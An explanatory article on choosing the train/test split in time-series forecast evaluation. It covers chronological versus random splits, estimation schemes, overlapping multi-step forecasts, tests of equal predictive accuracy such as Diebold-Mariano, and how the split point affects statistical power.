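# Choosing the Train/Test Split in Time-Series Forecasting, and Why Test Data Should Be Used Once

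## What is a train/test split in forecasting?

A time series records one quantity over time, such as monthly sales or daily electricity use. To judge how well a method would forecast such a series, an analyst usually picks a date in the record, fits the method to the observations up to that date, and uses it to forecast the later ones. The record already contains those later values, so the analyst can score the forecasts immediately.

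The split point is the date that divides the series in two. The data before it form the fitting period, called the training set in machine learning, and results on them are in-sample. The data after it form the test period, or holdout set, which the analyst does not use to fit or choose models. Results on the test period are out-of-sample. Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, a survey of tests of forecast accuracy, write T for the total number of observations, R for the number in the first fitting period and P for the number in the test period, so T = R + P. The split fraction, ρ = R/T, is the share of the sample before the first forecast. Some papers give P/R instead; ρ = 0.8 is equivalent to P/R = 0.25.

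### Why a good fit to old data proves little

A common score is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between the outcomes y and the forecasts ŷ:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (y − ŷ)²

Analysts compute the average forecast error on withheld data because the model's coefficients were chosen to make the errors on the fitting period small. Some of that reduction in error comes from patterns that will recur and some from chance features of the sample, and the fitting procedure does not separate the two.

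For ordinary linear regression, we can calculate how far in-sample error understates error on new data. Suppose the model is correct, with k coefficients and R observations, and the noise is independent with variance σ². The expected in-sample MSE is then σ²(1 − k/R), while the expected MSE on fresh outcomes at the same predictor values is σ²(1 + k/R). With ten coefficients and 96 months of data, the first is about 10% below the noise variance and the second about 10% above it. When k reaches R, the in-sample error is zero whatever the data. *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a section of a forecasting textbook, makes the general point that a model with enough parameters can always fit the data perfectly.

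The gap can also be tiny. In the same textbook section, a method that extends the average past change of the Dow Jones index has a root mean squared error (the square root of the MSE) of 22.5 in-sample and 22.7 for true one-day forecasts. That method estimates a single number from a few hundred days, so, unlike a flexible model, it can hardly fit chance patterns in the data.

### Why the cut follows the calendar

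In much of machine learning, the analyst sets aside a random portion of the observations for testing. This works when the observations are independent. But neighbouring values in a time series usually resemble each other, and a random split puts some neighbours in the training set and others in the test set.

*Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) compares a random 80:20 split with an 80:20 split by date, using six models of fuel use and records from a Canadian Coast Guard ship. Training and test scores were close for every model under the random split, but they diverged sharply under the date split for the models built from many decision trees. The random split had put records from just before and after nearly every test point into the training data, so it tested how well a model fills gaps between known records, whereas a forecaster has no later records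 to use.

*RainCheck* (2026) tested a model that predicted the next day's rain in Bangladesh from only the station and the date. Its R² (the share of variance explained) was 0.19 under a random split, but 0.08 when the fitting data ended in 1999 and the test data began in 2005. Under the random split, it also told wet days from dry ones better than any model did under the split by date, including models that used the previous week's rainfall. Anyone who saw only the random-split figures would wrongly conclude that the date predicts the next day's rain better than recent weather does. A random split leaves rainfall from other stations on the day being predicted in the fitting data.

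Shuffling can be justified under some conditions. In *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) defend random cross-validation, in which every observation takes a turn as test data, for models that predict a series only from its own recent values. The series must be stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time, and the model must leave no correlation between successive errors. The method makes full use of the data, which matters when a series is short. In *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019) also found cross-validation usable on stationary series, but on real-world series whose behaviour shifts over time, methods that kept the data in time order estimated future error most accurately. Analysts rarely know in advance that a real series is stationary, so splitting by date is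 the safer default.

### Validation data and test data

Most forecasting work needs a third stretch of data, called the validation period. Analysts compare scores on it to choose settings that fitting does not determine, such as how many past months to use or when to stop training a neural network. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026), a benchmark on 38 houses, uses the 359 days from 24 June 2024 to 17 June 2025 for testing. It uses the 180 days before that only for tuning and for deciding when to stop training, and everything earlier for fitting.

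The best validation score is likely to overstate future accuracy, even though no model was fitted to those 180 days, because the winning model was partly lucky in that particular half-year. The more candidates there are, the more luck the winner is likely to have had. Test scores avoid this problem only as long as nobody uses them to choose anything. Validation data and test data therefore differ in how people use the scores. Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz (2018), in *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning*, make this a rule for investment research, that someone who sees why a model failed out of sample and revises it until it passes no longer has an out-of-sample test. Forecasters often call scores on either kind of data "out-of-sample", which obscures the distinction.

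### Origins, horizons and estimation schemes

The forecast origin is the date of the last observation available to a forecast. The horizon, h, is the number of steps ahead of the origin. An analyst may keep a single origin at the split point or move it forward through the test period. If the origin moves, the analyst also has to decide whether and how to re-estimate the model's coefficients, and Clark and McCracken distinguish three schemes. The table shows which months each scheme uses for estimation when the first fitting period has 96 months.

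| Scheme | Estimation | Origin at month 96 | Origin at month 97 | Origin at month 108 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | once, at the first origin | 1–96 | 1–96 | 1–96 |
| Recursive | again at each origin, on all data so far | 1–96 | 1–97 | 1–108 |
| Rolling | again at each origin, on the latest R observations | 1–96 | 2–97 | 13–108 |

The terms are easy to confuse because a rolling *origin* can be used with any of the three schemes, including the fixed *scheme*. Under the fixed scheme, the coefficients stay the same as the origin moves, but new observations still enter the forecasts as inputs. Machine-learning texts usually call the recursive scheme an expanding window.

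Long horizons also create a leak that is easy to miss. A model that forecasts twelve months ahead in one step learns from pairs of one month's predictors and the outcome a year later. If the first test forecast is made in month 96 for month 108, training pairs with outcomes in months 97 to 107 leak future information. Those outcomes come before the test outcome, but they were still unknown in month 96. *4Cast Lab* (2026), which describes an open-source forecasting application, avoids this by deleting the last h − 1 rows before fitting, where h is the horizon in months.

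### How many forecasts a test period holds

Suppose an analyst has ten years of monthly data (T = 120) and wants forecasts up to a year ahead. Splitting the data after month 96 leaves R = 96 months for training and P = 24 for testing, so ρ = 0.8.

With a single origin at month 96, the test yields one forecast at each horizon from 1 to 12, so only the error for month 108 measures the method's accuracy twelve months ahead. Svetunkov (2025) notes in *Rolling Origin* that an outlier or a sudden shift in level can then make a poor model look better than a more suitable one.

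If the origin moves forward one month at a time, the last origin that leaves room for a twelve-month forecast is month 108, so there are thirteen origins, months 96 to 108. In general, a test period of P observations holds P − h + 1 forecasts at horizon h, here 24 − 12 + 1 = 13. By the same formula, the 20-year test period in *Forecasting age distribution of deaths across countries* (2025) gives 20 one-year forecasts, 19 two-year forecasts, and so on down to a single 20-year forecast.

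| Horizon (months) | Forecasts from one origin | Forecasts from monthly origins | Separate stretches of that length in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 3 | 1 | 22 | 8 |
| 6 | 1 | 19 | 4 |
| 12 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

The thirteen twelve-month forecasts provide much less evidence than their number suggests, because they overlap. The forecast from month 96 covers months 97 to 108, and the next covers months 98 to 109, so they share eleven months and any unforeseen events in them. If a strike in month 105 disturbs the series for a year, all nine forecasts with origins from 96 to 104 miss it, and nine of the thirteen errors share one cause. *4Cast Lab* gives the general rule that when the horizon h is greater than one, errors are correlated up to h − 1 steps apart, even when the forecast is the best possible. The 24 test months contain only two years that do not overlap, so the evidence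 for a twelve-month forecast is closer to two cases than to thirteen.

This overlap can be extreme. *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series* (2026) moves a 400-day window forward one day at a time, so neighbouring windows share 399 days. The study therefore uses the share of windows with a positive result to describe how long an effect lasted, and does not count the windows as independent replications. Moving the origin is still better than making a single forecast, and Tashman's (2000) review of out-of-sample testing recommends it, along with using several test periods.

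### Telling a better model from a lucky one

Most evaluations compare two methods, and the difference between their MSEs is partly due to chance. A statistical test starts by assuming that the two methods are equally accurate. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a difference at least as large as the one observed. If the p-value falls below a threshold, commonly 0.05, the analyst rejects the assumption and concludes that one method is better.

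The false rejection rate of such a test is how often it finds a difference when none exists, and it should be 5% with a threshold of 0.05. Power is how often the test detects a real difference. A short test period usually means low power, because noise can hide a real but modest advantage when there are only a few forecasts.

In many comparisons, one model extends the other. For example, an economist might forecast inflation from past inflation, then add unemployment as a second predictor. These models are nested because setting the coefficients on unemployment to zero turns the larger model into the smaller one. Standard tests can't be relied on for nested models. If the extra coefficients are zero, the two models with their true coefficients make identical errors every month, so the difference between their errors has no variance, which an ordinary test needs. Clark and McCracken describe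 tests designed for this case.

### A backtest is an imitation

Clark and McCracken call this exercise "pseudo-out-of-sample", a term they take from the economists James Stock and Mark Watson. It is "pseudo" because a test on old data, or backtest, imitates a forecaster who does not know what comes after the origin, and the analyst who runs it very often does know. Arnott and colleagues point out that financial researchers have lived through their own holdout periods, remember when markets rose and fell, and pick variables with that memory. They consider only live trading truly out of sample, and even newly digitised records from the 1920s a partial remedy, since well-informed researchers know how that history went too.

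The objection is strongest for well-known series such as stock prices. Few analysts would remember the daily electricity use of 38 houses. Official statistics pose a separate problem because agencies revise figures such as gross domestic product after first publishing them. A backtest on the current data may therefore use numbers that no forecaster had at the time.

### Where to cut, and how often to look

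A later split point leaves more data for estimating the model but fewer forecasts to score. Clark and McCracken found the literature "largely silent" on the best choice. In the studies they cite, the ratio of test to training observations ranges from 0.05 to 10, which means the test period takes up between about 5% and 91% of the sample. The textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* gives a typical test size of about 20% of the sample and recommends a test period at least as long as the longest forecast horizon required.

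The analyst also has to decide how many times to use the test period. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), which compares forecasts of the carbon intensity of Nordic electricity, excludes almost all of the first half of 2026 from its fresh holdout because an earlier version of the baseline system had already used 1 January to 29 June as its final test. As a result, the fresh holdout has only 14 daily origins in each zone. Since each forecast covers 96 hours, the holdout spans only about four separate windows.

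Choosing a cut and limiting reuse of the test data are one problem, because trying a second cut means testing on some of the same data again. In the 120-month example, suppose the analyst has scored a model on months 97 to 120, dislikes the result, and wonders whether a cut after month 84 would have been fairer. The new test period, months 85 to 120, contains every month of the old one, so the analyst has already seen how the model performs on two thirds of it. A cut after month 108 would add no new test months. An analyst who tries a second cut and reports the more flattering result has in effect tuned the split point on the test data. Hansen and Timmermann (2011) show that this freedom to choose the split point can more than triple the rejection rates of conventional tests.

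## What is gained and lost by moving the split point?

Brooks, Burke and Stanescu (2016), in *Finite sample weighting of recursive forecast errors*, explain that a very early split point leaves too little data to estimate the model's coefficients well, which makes its forecasts imprecise, while a very late one leaves too few forecasts for the MSE to be reliable. How much each problem matters depends largely on how many coefficients the model has.

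### Forecasting by the mean

Suppose the monthly observations are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the analyst forecasts every test month by the average of the R fitting months. The forecast error then has two parts. The new month deviates from μ by an amount with variance σ², which no method could foresee. The estimated mean also misses μ, by an amount with variance σ²/R. These parts are independent, so their variances add up:

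expected squared error = σ² + σ²/R = σ²(1 + 1/R)

The term 1/R is the estimation penalty, the price of not knowing μ.

The analyst never sees this expected value, only the average of P squared errors. The square of a normal error with variance σ² has a variance of 2σ⁴, so an average of P such squares has a standard error (its typical distance from the expected value) of about σ²√(2/P). For the ten-year series with T = 120, three possible cuts give these figures, all as percentages of σ²:

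| Fitting months (R) | Test months (P) | Estimation penalty | Standard error of the test MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 24 | 1.0% | 29% |
| 60 | 60 | 1.7% | 18% |
| 24 | 96 | 4.2% | 14% |

At every split point, the noise in the score is much larger than the estimation penalty. Splitting after month 24 instead of month 96 halves the standard error and makes the forecasts about 3% worse, a loss too small to notice in the score. Further precision requires much more data because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of test months. A standard error of 5% would require 800 test months, or almost 67 years.

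### Models with more coefficients

For a linear regression, Brooks and colleagues give the variance of a one-step forecast error as σ²(1 + x′(X′X)⁻¹x), where X holds the predictors in the fitting months and x holds their values in the month to forecast. The second term in the parentheses is the estimation penalty. It averages k/(R − k − 1) if the k predictors are independent normal draws with mean zero. With ten predictors, the penalty is 12% at R = 96, 20% at R = 60 and 77% at R = 24. At the earliest cut, poorly estimated coefficients account for more than 40% of the expected squared error, so the extra test months come with much less accurate forecasts.

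The penalty can also change which of two models forecasts better. Clark and McCracken point out that a smaller model may forecast as well as a larger one, or better, even when the larger one contains a predictor that matters. Suppose the noise has variance 1 and the extra predictor has variance 1 and a coefficient of 0.15. Leaving the predictor out adds 0.15², or about 2.3%, to the expected squared error. Including it adds about 1/R, which is 1.0% at R = 96, 1.7% at R = 60 and 4.2% at R = 24. Moving the split from month 24 to month 60 therefore changes the expected winner from the smaller model to the larger one.

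If the extra predictor is useless, estimating its coefficient adds noise to the larger model's forecasts, so the smaller model has the lower expected MSE wherever the data are split. Clark and West (2005), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, propose adjusting the MSEs for this noise before testing whether the predictor has any value.

Re-estimation reduces the penalty from an early cut. Under the recursive scheme, the fitting sample grows as the origin moves, so later forecasts carry a smaller penalty. In Clark and McCracken's condition for two nested models to forecast equally well, the recursive scheme multiplies the penalty by ln(1 + P/R)/(P/R), while a rolling window leaves it unchanged. For the cut after month 24, P/R is 4 and the factor is 0.40, which lowers the average penalty for one coefficient from 4.2% to 1.7%. The larger model in the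 example would then again be expected to forecast better.

A very short series may have no acceptable split point. Krüger and Plett (2024), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, had only 32 years of errors from German growth forecasts. A long fitting sample would have left too few test years to tell their methods apart, and a short one risked erratic fits. They therefore dropped the split by date and predicted each year from a model fitted on all the others, including later ones.

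### Which model the score describes

After testing, the analyst normally refits the chosen model on all T observations before using it. *Parameter Estimation Step*, a page of SAS's forecasting software documentation, explains that most models of a single series give the most weight to the latest observations. Those observations are in the holdout set, so a model fitted without them can forecast poorly. The test score therefore comes from a model that was fitted on R observations and is discarded after the refit.

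Refitting hardly changes the penalty for the mean forecast, which falls from 1.0% at R = 96 to 0.8% at T = 120. For the regression with ten predictors, the penalty after refitting is 9%. The test error overstates the refitted model's expected squared error by about 3% of σ² if the split comes after month 96, and by 68% of σ² if it comes after month 24.

A test can also aim at the accuracy the model would have with its true coefficients, which matters to an economist who asks whether unemployment helps to predict inflation at all. Calhoun (2009), in *Limit theory for overfit models*, simulated such a test. The model forecast a series from four of its own past values and four of a second series. The test checked whether the model's MSE was higher than it would be with the true coefficients, and should have found that it was in 10% of the simulations. With R = 80, it did so in 15% at P = 40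 and in 21% at P = 160. The longer test period gave a more precise measure of the estimated model's error, which really was higher than it would have been with the true coefficients.

Calhoun also worked out when a test score describes the refitted model, for regressions in which the number of predictors grows in proportion to the sample. Refitting can change the expected loss by an amount of order √(P/R), so P/T must approach zero as the sample grows for the score to converge to the refitted model's accuracy. For a valid confidence interval, the change from refitting must also be small relative to the score's standard error, which shrinks like 1/√P, so P²/T must approach zero.

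Such a limit gives no exact cutoff, but common practice is far from it. With T = 120, P²/T is 4.8 for 24 test months and 30 for 60. Keeping it below 1 would allow at most ten test months, and with ten the MSE would have a standard error of 45%. Calhoun therefore rejects the usual advice to hold back a third or half of the data, and concedes that these scores may have limited use in macroeconomics. *Out-of-sample comparisons of overfit models* (2014) repeats the condition on P²/T and adds that, in simulations, tests with large P had low power, which may favour simple benchmarks too much.

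This matters more when the ratio of predictors to observations is high. Calhoun finds that the ratio reaches almost 0.3 in some well-known exchange-rate models, but lies between 0.01 and 0.08 in a prominent set of output and inflation forecasts. When the ratio is near 0.01, the refitted model is almost the same as the one the analyst tested.

Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, argues that anyone choosing between models, as opposed to forecasts, should use the whole sample, because holding out data loses information. The Akaike information criterion, for example, uses the whole sample and multiplies the in-sample MSE by e^(2k/T) to penalize extra coefficients. With k = 10 coefficients and T = 120 observations, the expected in-sample MSE is 0.917σ² and the multiplier is 1.18, which gives 1.083σ². That matches σ²(1 + k/T), the expected error on fresh outcomes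 at the same predictor values.

The match depends on the model being correct and the relationship staying the same. Clark and McCracken think the strongest argument for out-of-sample tests is that, unlike in-sample tests, they can detect changes in predictive ability over time. Diebold accepts a narrower claim, that these tests help show how models performed in particular historical episodes.

### Comparing two models on the same dates

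The standard errors above are for one model's score. For comparing two forecasts, the usual tool is a test that Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. For each test month, the analyst computes the loss differential, the difference between the two squared errors:

d = e₁² − e₂²

The average of d over the test period, d̄, equals the difference between the two MSEs. The test statistic is

DM = d̄ / (standard error of d̄)

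If the forecasts are equally accurate, DM roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so we can reject equal accuracy at the 5% level when DM is above 1.96 or below -1.96. In Diebold's example, the MSE is 1.80 for survey forecasts of inflation and 1.92 for forecasts from bond prices, and the test is used to judge whether luck could explain the gap of 0.12.

The test can be used without knowing how the forecasts were made, so it also works for surveys and expert judgement. It assumes that the mean and variance of d stay constant over time, and that the correlation between two values of d depends only on how far apart they are. The variance must also be above zero, a condition that nested models can violate. Calhoun finds that a one-sided version remains valid, though conservative, when a model with many coefficients is compared with a simple benchmark.

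Scoring both forecasts on the same dates makes the comparison much more precise, because the same surprises usually cause errors in both. If a strike makes one model miss by 10 and the other by 11, their squared errors are 100 and 121. The strike greatly increases each model's MSE, but the loss differential (the difference between the squared errors) is only 21.

For normal errors with equal variance σ² and correlation r, the variance of d is 4σ⁴(1 − r²), so

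standard error of d̄ = 2σ²√((1 − r²)/P)

With 24 test months and independent errors, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is 41% of σ², compared with 29% for a single score, because both scores contribute noise. Testing the models on different dates also gives 41%. If they are tested on the same months and their errors have a correlation of r = 0.9, the standard error falls to 18%. Whenever r is above about 0.71, the data measure the difference between the two models more precisely than the accuracy of either one.

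### Serial correlation and the effective number of forecasts

The formula assumes that each month's loss differential is independent of the last. When successive values resemble each other, the variance of d̄ becomes

(γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + …)/P

where γ₀ is the variance of d and γⱼ is the covariance between values j months apart. The Diebold-Mariano test estimates this sum from the data. Suppose the correlation between values j months apart is φʲ. The P forecasts are then worth about P(1 − φ)/(1 + φ) independent ones. At φ = 0.5, 96 test months are worth 32, and at φ = 0.9 they are worth only five.

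Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, simulated how this affects the test. One forecast left out a constant, and the other left out a predictor that carried over from one period to the next with correlation φ. They ran 10,000 repetitions with equally accurate forecasts and 10,000 in which the MSEs differed by the variance of the unpredictable noise. These are the shares in which the test found a difference, with a standard error that covers correlations up to about √P periods apart:

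| φ of the omitted predictor | Real difference, P = 50 | Real difference, P = 100 | No difference, P = 50 | No difference, P = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 99% | 5% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 83% | 6% | 5% |
| 0.75 | 12% | 24% | 9% | 8% |
| 0.95 | 34% | 27% | 38% | 31% |

The test loses power partly because a more persistent predictor also varies more. Still, it detected the difference far less often with 100 forecasts at φ = 0.75 than with 50 at φ = 0.5. At φ = 0.95, the test was slightly more likely to find a difference when none existed.

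A bad benchmark can be harder to beat in a test of equal accuracy than a good one. Coroneo and Iacone compared a simple regression forecast of euro-area inflation with a constant forecast of 2% over 44 quarters. Two quarters ahead, the regression's MSE was 0.35 and the constant's was 1.42. But inflation stayed below 2% for years at a time, so the constant's errors were highly persistent, and they report that the test failed to reject equal accuracy.

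### How large an improvement has to be

Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, asked how much test data an analyst needs before a given reduction in MSE is significant. He simulated pairs of forecast-error series with mean zero and equal true variance, so neither imaginary model was better. For each pair he computed the ratio of the sample variances, which is also the ratio of the MSEs when the mean error is zero. He found the ratio that only 5% of a million pairs exceeded. In a real comparison, the MSE ratio has to exceed that value to be significant at the 5% level.

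The table gives his results for normal errors without serial correlation. The brackets convert each ratio into the equivalent reduction in MSE.

| Test observations | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 between models | Correlation 0.9 between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.18 (69%) | 2.77 (64%) | 1.69 (41%) |
| 20 | 2.16 (54%) | 1.96 (49%) | 1.41 (29%) |
| 40 | 1.70 (41%) | 1.59 (37%) | 1.27 (21%) |
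| 80 | 1.45 (31%) | 1.38 (28%) | 1.18 (15%) |
| 160 | 1.29 (22%) | 1.25 (20%) | 1.12 (11%) |

Ashley concludes that detecting a 20% reduction in MSE typically requires more than 100 test observations, and that far fewer than 40 are unlikely to be adequate for any comparison. His wording is a little too strict, because he describes an MSE ratio of 1.21 as a 21% drop when it is a 17% drop. A 20% reduction corresponds to a ratio of 1.25. Detecting it requires more than 160 observations when the errors are independent and 160 when their correlation is 0.5, but only a little over 40 when it is 0.9.

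These are the smallest observed improvements that would be significant. If the true improvement is exactly that large, the observed one will be smaller, and so not significant, about half the time. By the standard-error formula above, detecting a real 20% reduction four times out of five takes about 95 forecasts when the correlation between the models' errors is 0.9, and about 370 when it is 0.5. Ashley's figure of 100 is therefore reasonable for an analyst planning a test, even when the models' errors are very similar.

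Serial correlation raises the requirement again. When the two models' errors each had a serial correlation of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.9 with each other, the threshold at 160 observations was 1.40, almost the same as for 20 observations without serial correlation. Ashley also tried a distribution with more extreme errors, which raised the threshold at 80 observations from 1.45 to 1.81 when the models' errors were independent, but only from 1.18 to 1.19 when they had a correlation of 0.9.

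Ashley applied the method to stock-price forecasts for the 96 quarters from 1975 to 1998. A time-series model's MSE was 16% lower than that of a no-change forecast and 8% lower than that of a constant-growth forecast. The model's errors had a correlation of 0.83 with those of each benchmark, which put the threshold at a ratio of 1.21. The Diebold-Mariano test gave p-values of 0.06 and 0.22, so neither improvement was significant at the 5% level, even with 24 years of forecasts.

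Fewer observations can be enough when two models are nearly identical. Two models of American wheat consumption, which differed only in the city whose wheat prices they used, had errors with a correlation of 0.99. One had a 19% lower MSE over 16 quarters, and the threshold was only 1.14. But both models had large errors in the third quarter of 1996. Without that quarter, the reduction was 15%, the threshold rose to 1.26, and the result was no longer significant at the 5% level.

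In the 120-month example, if the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the smallest significant reduction in MSE is roughly 26% for a split after month 96, 17% after month 60 and 14% after month 24. This agrees with Hansen and Timmermann (2012), who found that power is greatest with long test periods. But if one of the models is the regression with ten predictors, splitting after month 24 adds 77% to its expected squared error, and a simple benchmark could easily beat a model that would outperform it after refitting.

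## Is there a best place for the split point?

Forecasters have no agreed rule for where to split a series. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, found "no broadly accepted guidelines". They quote Welch and Goyal (2008), who wrote that it is "not clear how to choose the periods" for fitting and testing. For simple models of stable relationships, statistical theory supports splitting early or not at all. A later split can be better for the many forecasting problems that differ from that case.

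### Rules in use

Some rules fix the length of the fitting period. Hansen and Timmermann cite two studies of macroeconomic forecasts where the researchers fit their models on the first 20 years of data, if available, and tested on the rest. This gives the first forecasts a reasonable basis. Other researchers reserve the last 10 or 20 years for testing, which guarantees a test of known length on recent data. In their textbook, Stock and Watson advise readers to "pick a date near the end of the sample". Hansen and Timmermann think round numbers such as 10 and 20 years are meant to make the choice less arbitrary. A researcher who adopts a customary number has less freedom to pick a date that makes the model look good, but the number may still be a poor choice.

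Percentages are more common in machine learning. In *STeP-TS*, a paper on a compact neural network for forecasting, Raum, Hoffmann and Bödecker (2026) divide each dataset in time order into fitting, validation and test data, using a ratio of 6:2:2 for records from electricity transformers and 7:1:2 for weather, traffic and electricity use. They give no statistical reason for these ratios. They follow a 2021 paper whose splits they describe as standard, which lets them compare their model with 13 others on the same dates.

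The table applies the main rules to 60 years of monthly data, with forecasts up to 12 months ahead.

| Rule | Purpose | Split fraction (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| Fit on the first 20 years | Usable estimates for the first forecast | 0.33 |
| Test on the last 20 years | A long test on fairly recent data | 0.67 |
| Test on the last 20% | A test period in proportion to the sample | 0.80 |
| Test on the last 10 years | A test on recent data | 0.83 |
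| Test on 12 months | At least one forecast at the longest horizon | 0.98 |

The rules disagree widely, and with only ten years of data the first one leaves no test period at all.

A test period needs to be at least as long as the longest forecast horizon, but even 20 forecasts may be too few for a reliable test of equal accuracy when the horizon is long. Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, simulated forecasts eight periods ahead from two equally accurate models. A standard version of the Diebold-Mariano test should have rejected equal accuracy in 10% of cases, but it did so in 27% with 20 forecasts and in 14% with 80.

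### Why an early cut gives a test more power

The clearest theoretical result concerns nested linear models. Suppose an economist adds one predictor to a regression and wants to know whether its true coefficient is zero. The economist forecasts with both versions under the recursive scheme. Hansen and Timmermann study the statistic

S = Σ (e₁² − e₂²) / σ²

where e₁ is the smaller model's forecast error, e₂ is the larger model's and σ² is the variance of the noise. The sum runs over the test period, so a high value of S favours the larger model. If the predictor is useless and the noise variance is constant, S behaves in large samples like

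√(1 − ρ) × (Z₁² − Z₂²) + ln ρ

where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The term ln ρ is negative because the larger model pays an estimation penalty for its extra coefficient. Under the recursive scheme, that penalty is about 1/R for the first forecast, 1/(R + 1) for the next and so on, and these add up to roughly ln(T/R), or −ln ρ. The factor √(1 − ρ) sets how widely S varies by chance.

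Now suppose the predictor does help. Let c be its true coefficient divided by its full-sample standard error. The average of S then rises by (1 − ρ)c², which is proportional to the length of the test period. Dividing by √(1 − ρ), the factor for chance variation, leaves a signal of c²√(1 − ρ), which weakens as the split moves later.

The power of the test depends on both the signal and the random part of S, which changes with c. The table gives the power for c = 3 and a false rejection rate of 5%, calculated from Hansen and Timmermann's formula.

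| Split fraction (ρ) | Relative signal, √(1 − ρ) | Power when c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | about 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.89 | about 77% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | about 67% |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | about 52% |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | about 45% |

Power falls throughout, though more slowly than the signal. Hansen and Timmermann found the same pattern for values of c from 1 to 4. At the popular 80:20 split, the test fails to detect this predictor almost half the time.

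In *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics* (2015), Hansen and Timmermann calculate that splitting the sample at 75% instead of 25% reduces statistical power as much as throwing away 42% of the observations. By the same calculation, splitting 120 months of data after month 96 instead of month 24 is like throwing away half of the months.

These results mainly assume stationarity, meaning that the predictor's effect, the variances of the predictors, and their correlations with each other stay the same throughout the sample. Every month is then equally good evidence about the coefficient, so using some months only for fitting wastes most of the evidence they contain. The results also require linear models fitted by least squares, and forecast errors that are uncorrelated when at least h steps apart, where h is the horizon.

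Even under these assumptions, Hansen and Timmermann warn against splitting as early as possible (choosing the smallest possible ρ), because the theory holds only if the first fitting period is long enough to give well-behaved estimates. A regression with ten predictors and twelve observations can produce wild forecasts, and a few of those could dominate the test results.

### Clark and McCracken's rule of thumb

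Clark and McCracken give similar advice for models that are not nested. When two such models are fitted by least squares and compared by MSE, errors in their coefficients do not affect the variance of the test statistic in large samples. The signal in the squared statistic is then proportional to P/T, the share of the sample in the test period, so power again rises as the split moves earlier. They suggest a ratio P/R of at least 1, "perhaps much higher", which makes the test period at least half of the sample.

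They found that the best cut is exactly in the middle in one case, when the analyst estimates a model once, under the fixed scheme, and wants to know whether its forecasts are too high or too low on average. If the forecast is the mean of the fitting period, the average forecast error has a variance of σ²/R + σ²/P, because both the fitting mean and the test mean are uncertain. With 120 months, the standard error of that average is 18% of σ for a cut after month 60, but 23% for a cut after either month 24 or month 96.

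For other tests, the best cut depends on variances the analyst doesn't know. Estimating them requires a trial run of out-of-sample forecasts on the same data. Clark and McCracken object that this is a form of pre-testing, and that a test at the estimated best cut may not follow the distribution assumed in the theory. They also stress that their rule is based only on power. False rejection rates are more likely to be wrong when P/R is large, particularly under the fixed and rolling schemes.

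### Testing on the full sample

If an earlier cut gives more power, a natural next step is to test without a cut. The economist can fit the larger regression to all T observations and use an ordinary t-test or F-test to check whether the new coefficient is zero. Inoue and Kilian (2002) argue for this in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*. They argue that when a predictor passes an in-sample test but fails out of sample, as often happens, the predictor may be real and the out-of-sample test too weak to detect it. Economists tend to conclude instead that the in-sample result was spurious.

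Adding predictors, even useless ones, always improves in-sample fit, but t-tests and F-tests allow for this because their critical values come from the distribution of the statistic when the predictor is useless. A single in-sample test planned in advance therefore has the correct false rejection rate, at least in large samples. The test becomes unreliable if the researcher tries many predictors and reports the best one. Inoue and Kilian point out that out-of-sample tests have the same weakness, since a researcher who sees a poor out-of-sample result can try another predictor. Hansen and Timmermann, in the 2015 paper, nevertheless think that overfitting is less likely to produce false findings out of sample.

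Inoue and Kilian compared the tests' power by simulating their large-sample distributions, with cuts between 30% and 70% of the sample and ten sizes of effect. The in-sample F-test had more power than all four out-of-sample tests in every combination. A one-sided t-test had even more power, because it can use the sign of the coefficient, which economic theory often predicts. The out-of-sample tests cannot use that information. For the predictor with c = 3, the two-sided in-sample test has a power of 85% and the one-sided test 91%, compared with about 52% for the out-of-sample test at ρ = 0.8.

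The advantage of in-sample tests is less consistent when the researcher chooses among predictors. Inoue and Kilian repeated the exercise, this time allowing a choice between two predictors and correcting the critical values for that choice. The one-sided t-test still had the most power in every case, but some recursive out-of-sample tests now had more power than the F-test in some cases.

Hansen and Timmermann later proved why the out-of-sample test is weaker. They used the Wald statistic, which for a single coefficient is the square of the estimate divided by its standard error. For one extra predictor and constant noise variance, their result is approximately

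S = W(T) − W(R) + ln ρ

where W(T) is the Wald statistic for the full sample and W(R) is the one for the first fitting period. In simulations with 200 observations, the correlation between the two sides of this kind of equation was between 0.93 and 0.98. So the out-of-sample test, which seems to need a new regression at every origin, is close to an in-sample test from which the researcher has subtracted the early evidence.

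For example, suppose a predictor has a t-statistic of 2.5 over 120 months. Then W(T) is 6.25, and an ordinary two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.012. If the evidence accumulated evenly, W(R) is the fraction ρ of that total:

| Cut after month | W(T) − W(R) | ln ρ | S | 5% critical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 5.00 | −1.61 | 3.39 | about 1.2 |
| 60 | 3.13 | −0.69 | 2.43 | about 1.6 |
| 96 | 1.25 | −0.22 | 1.03 | about 1.2 |

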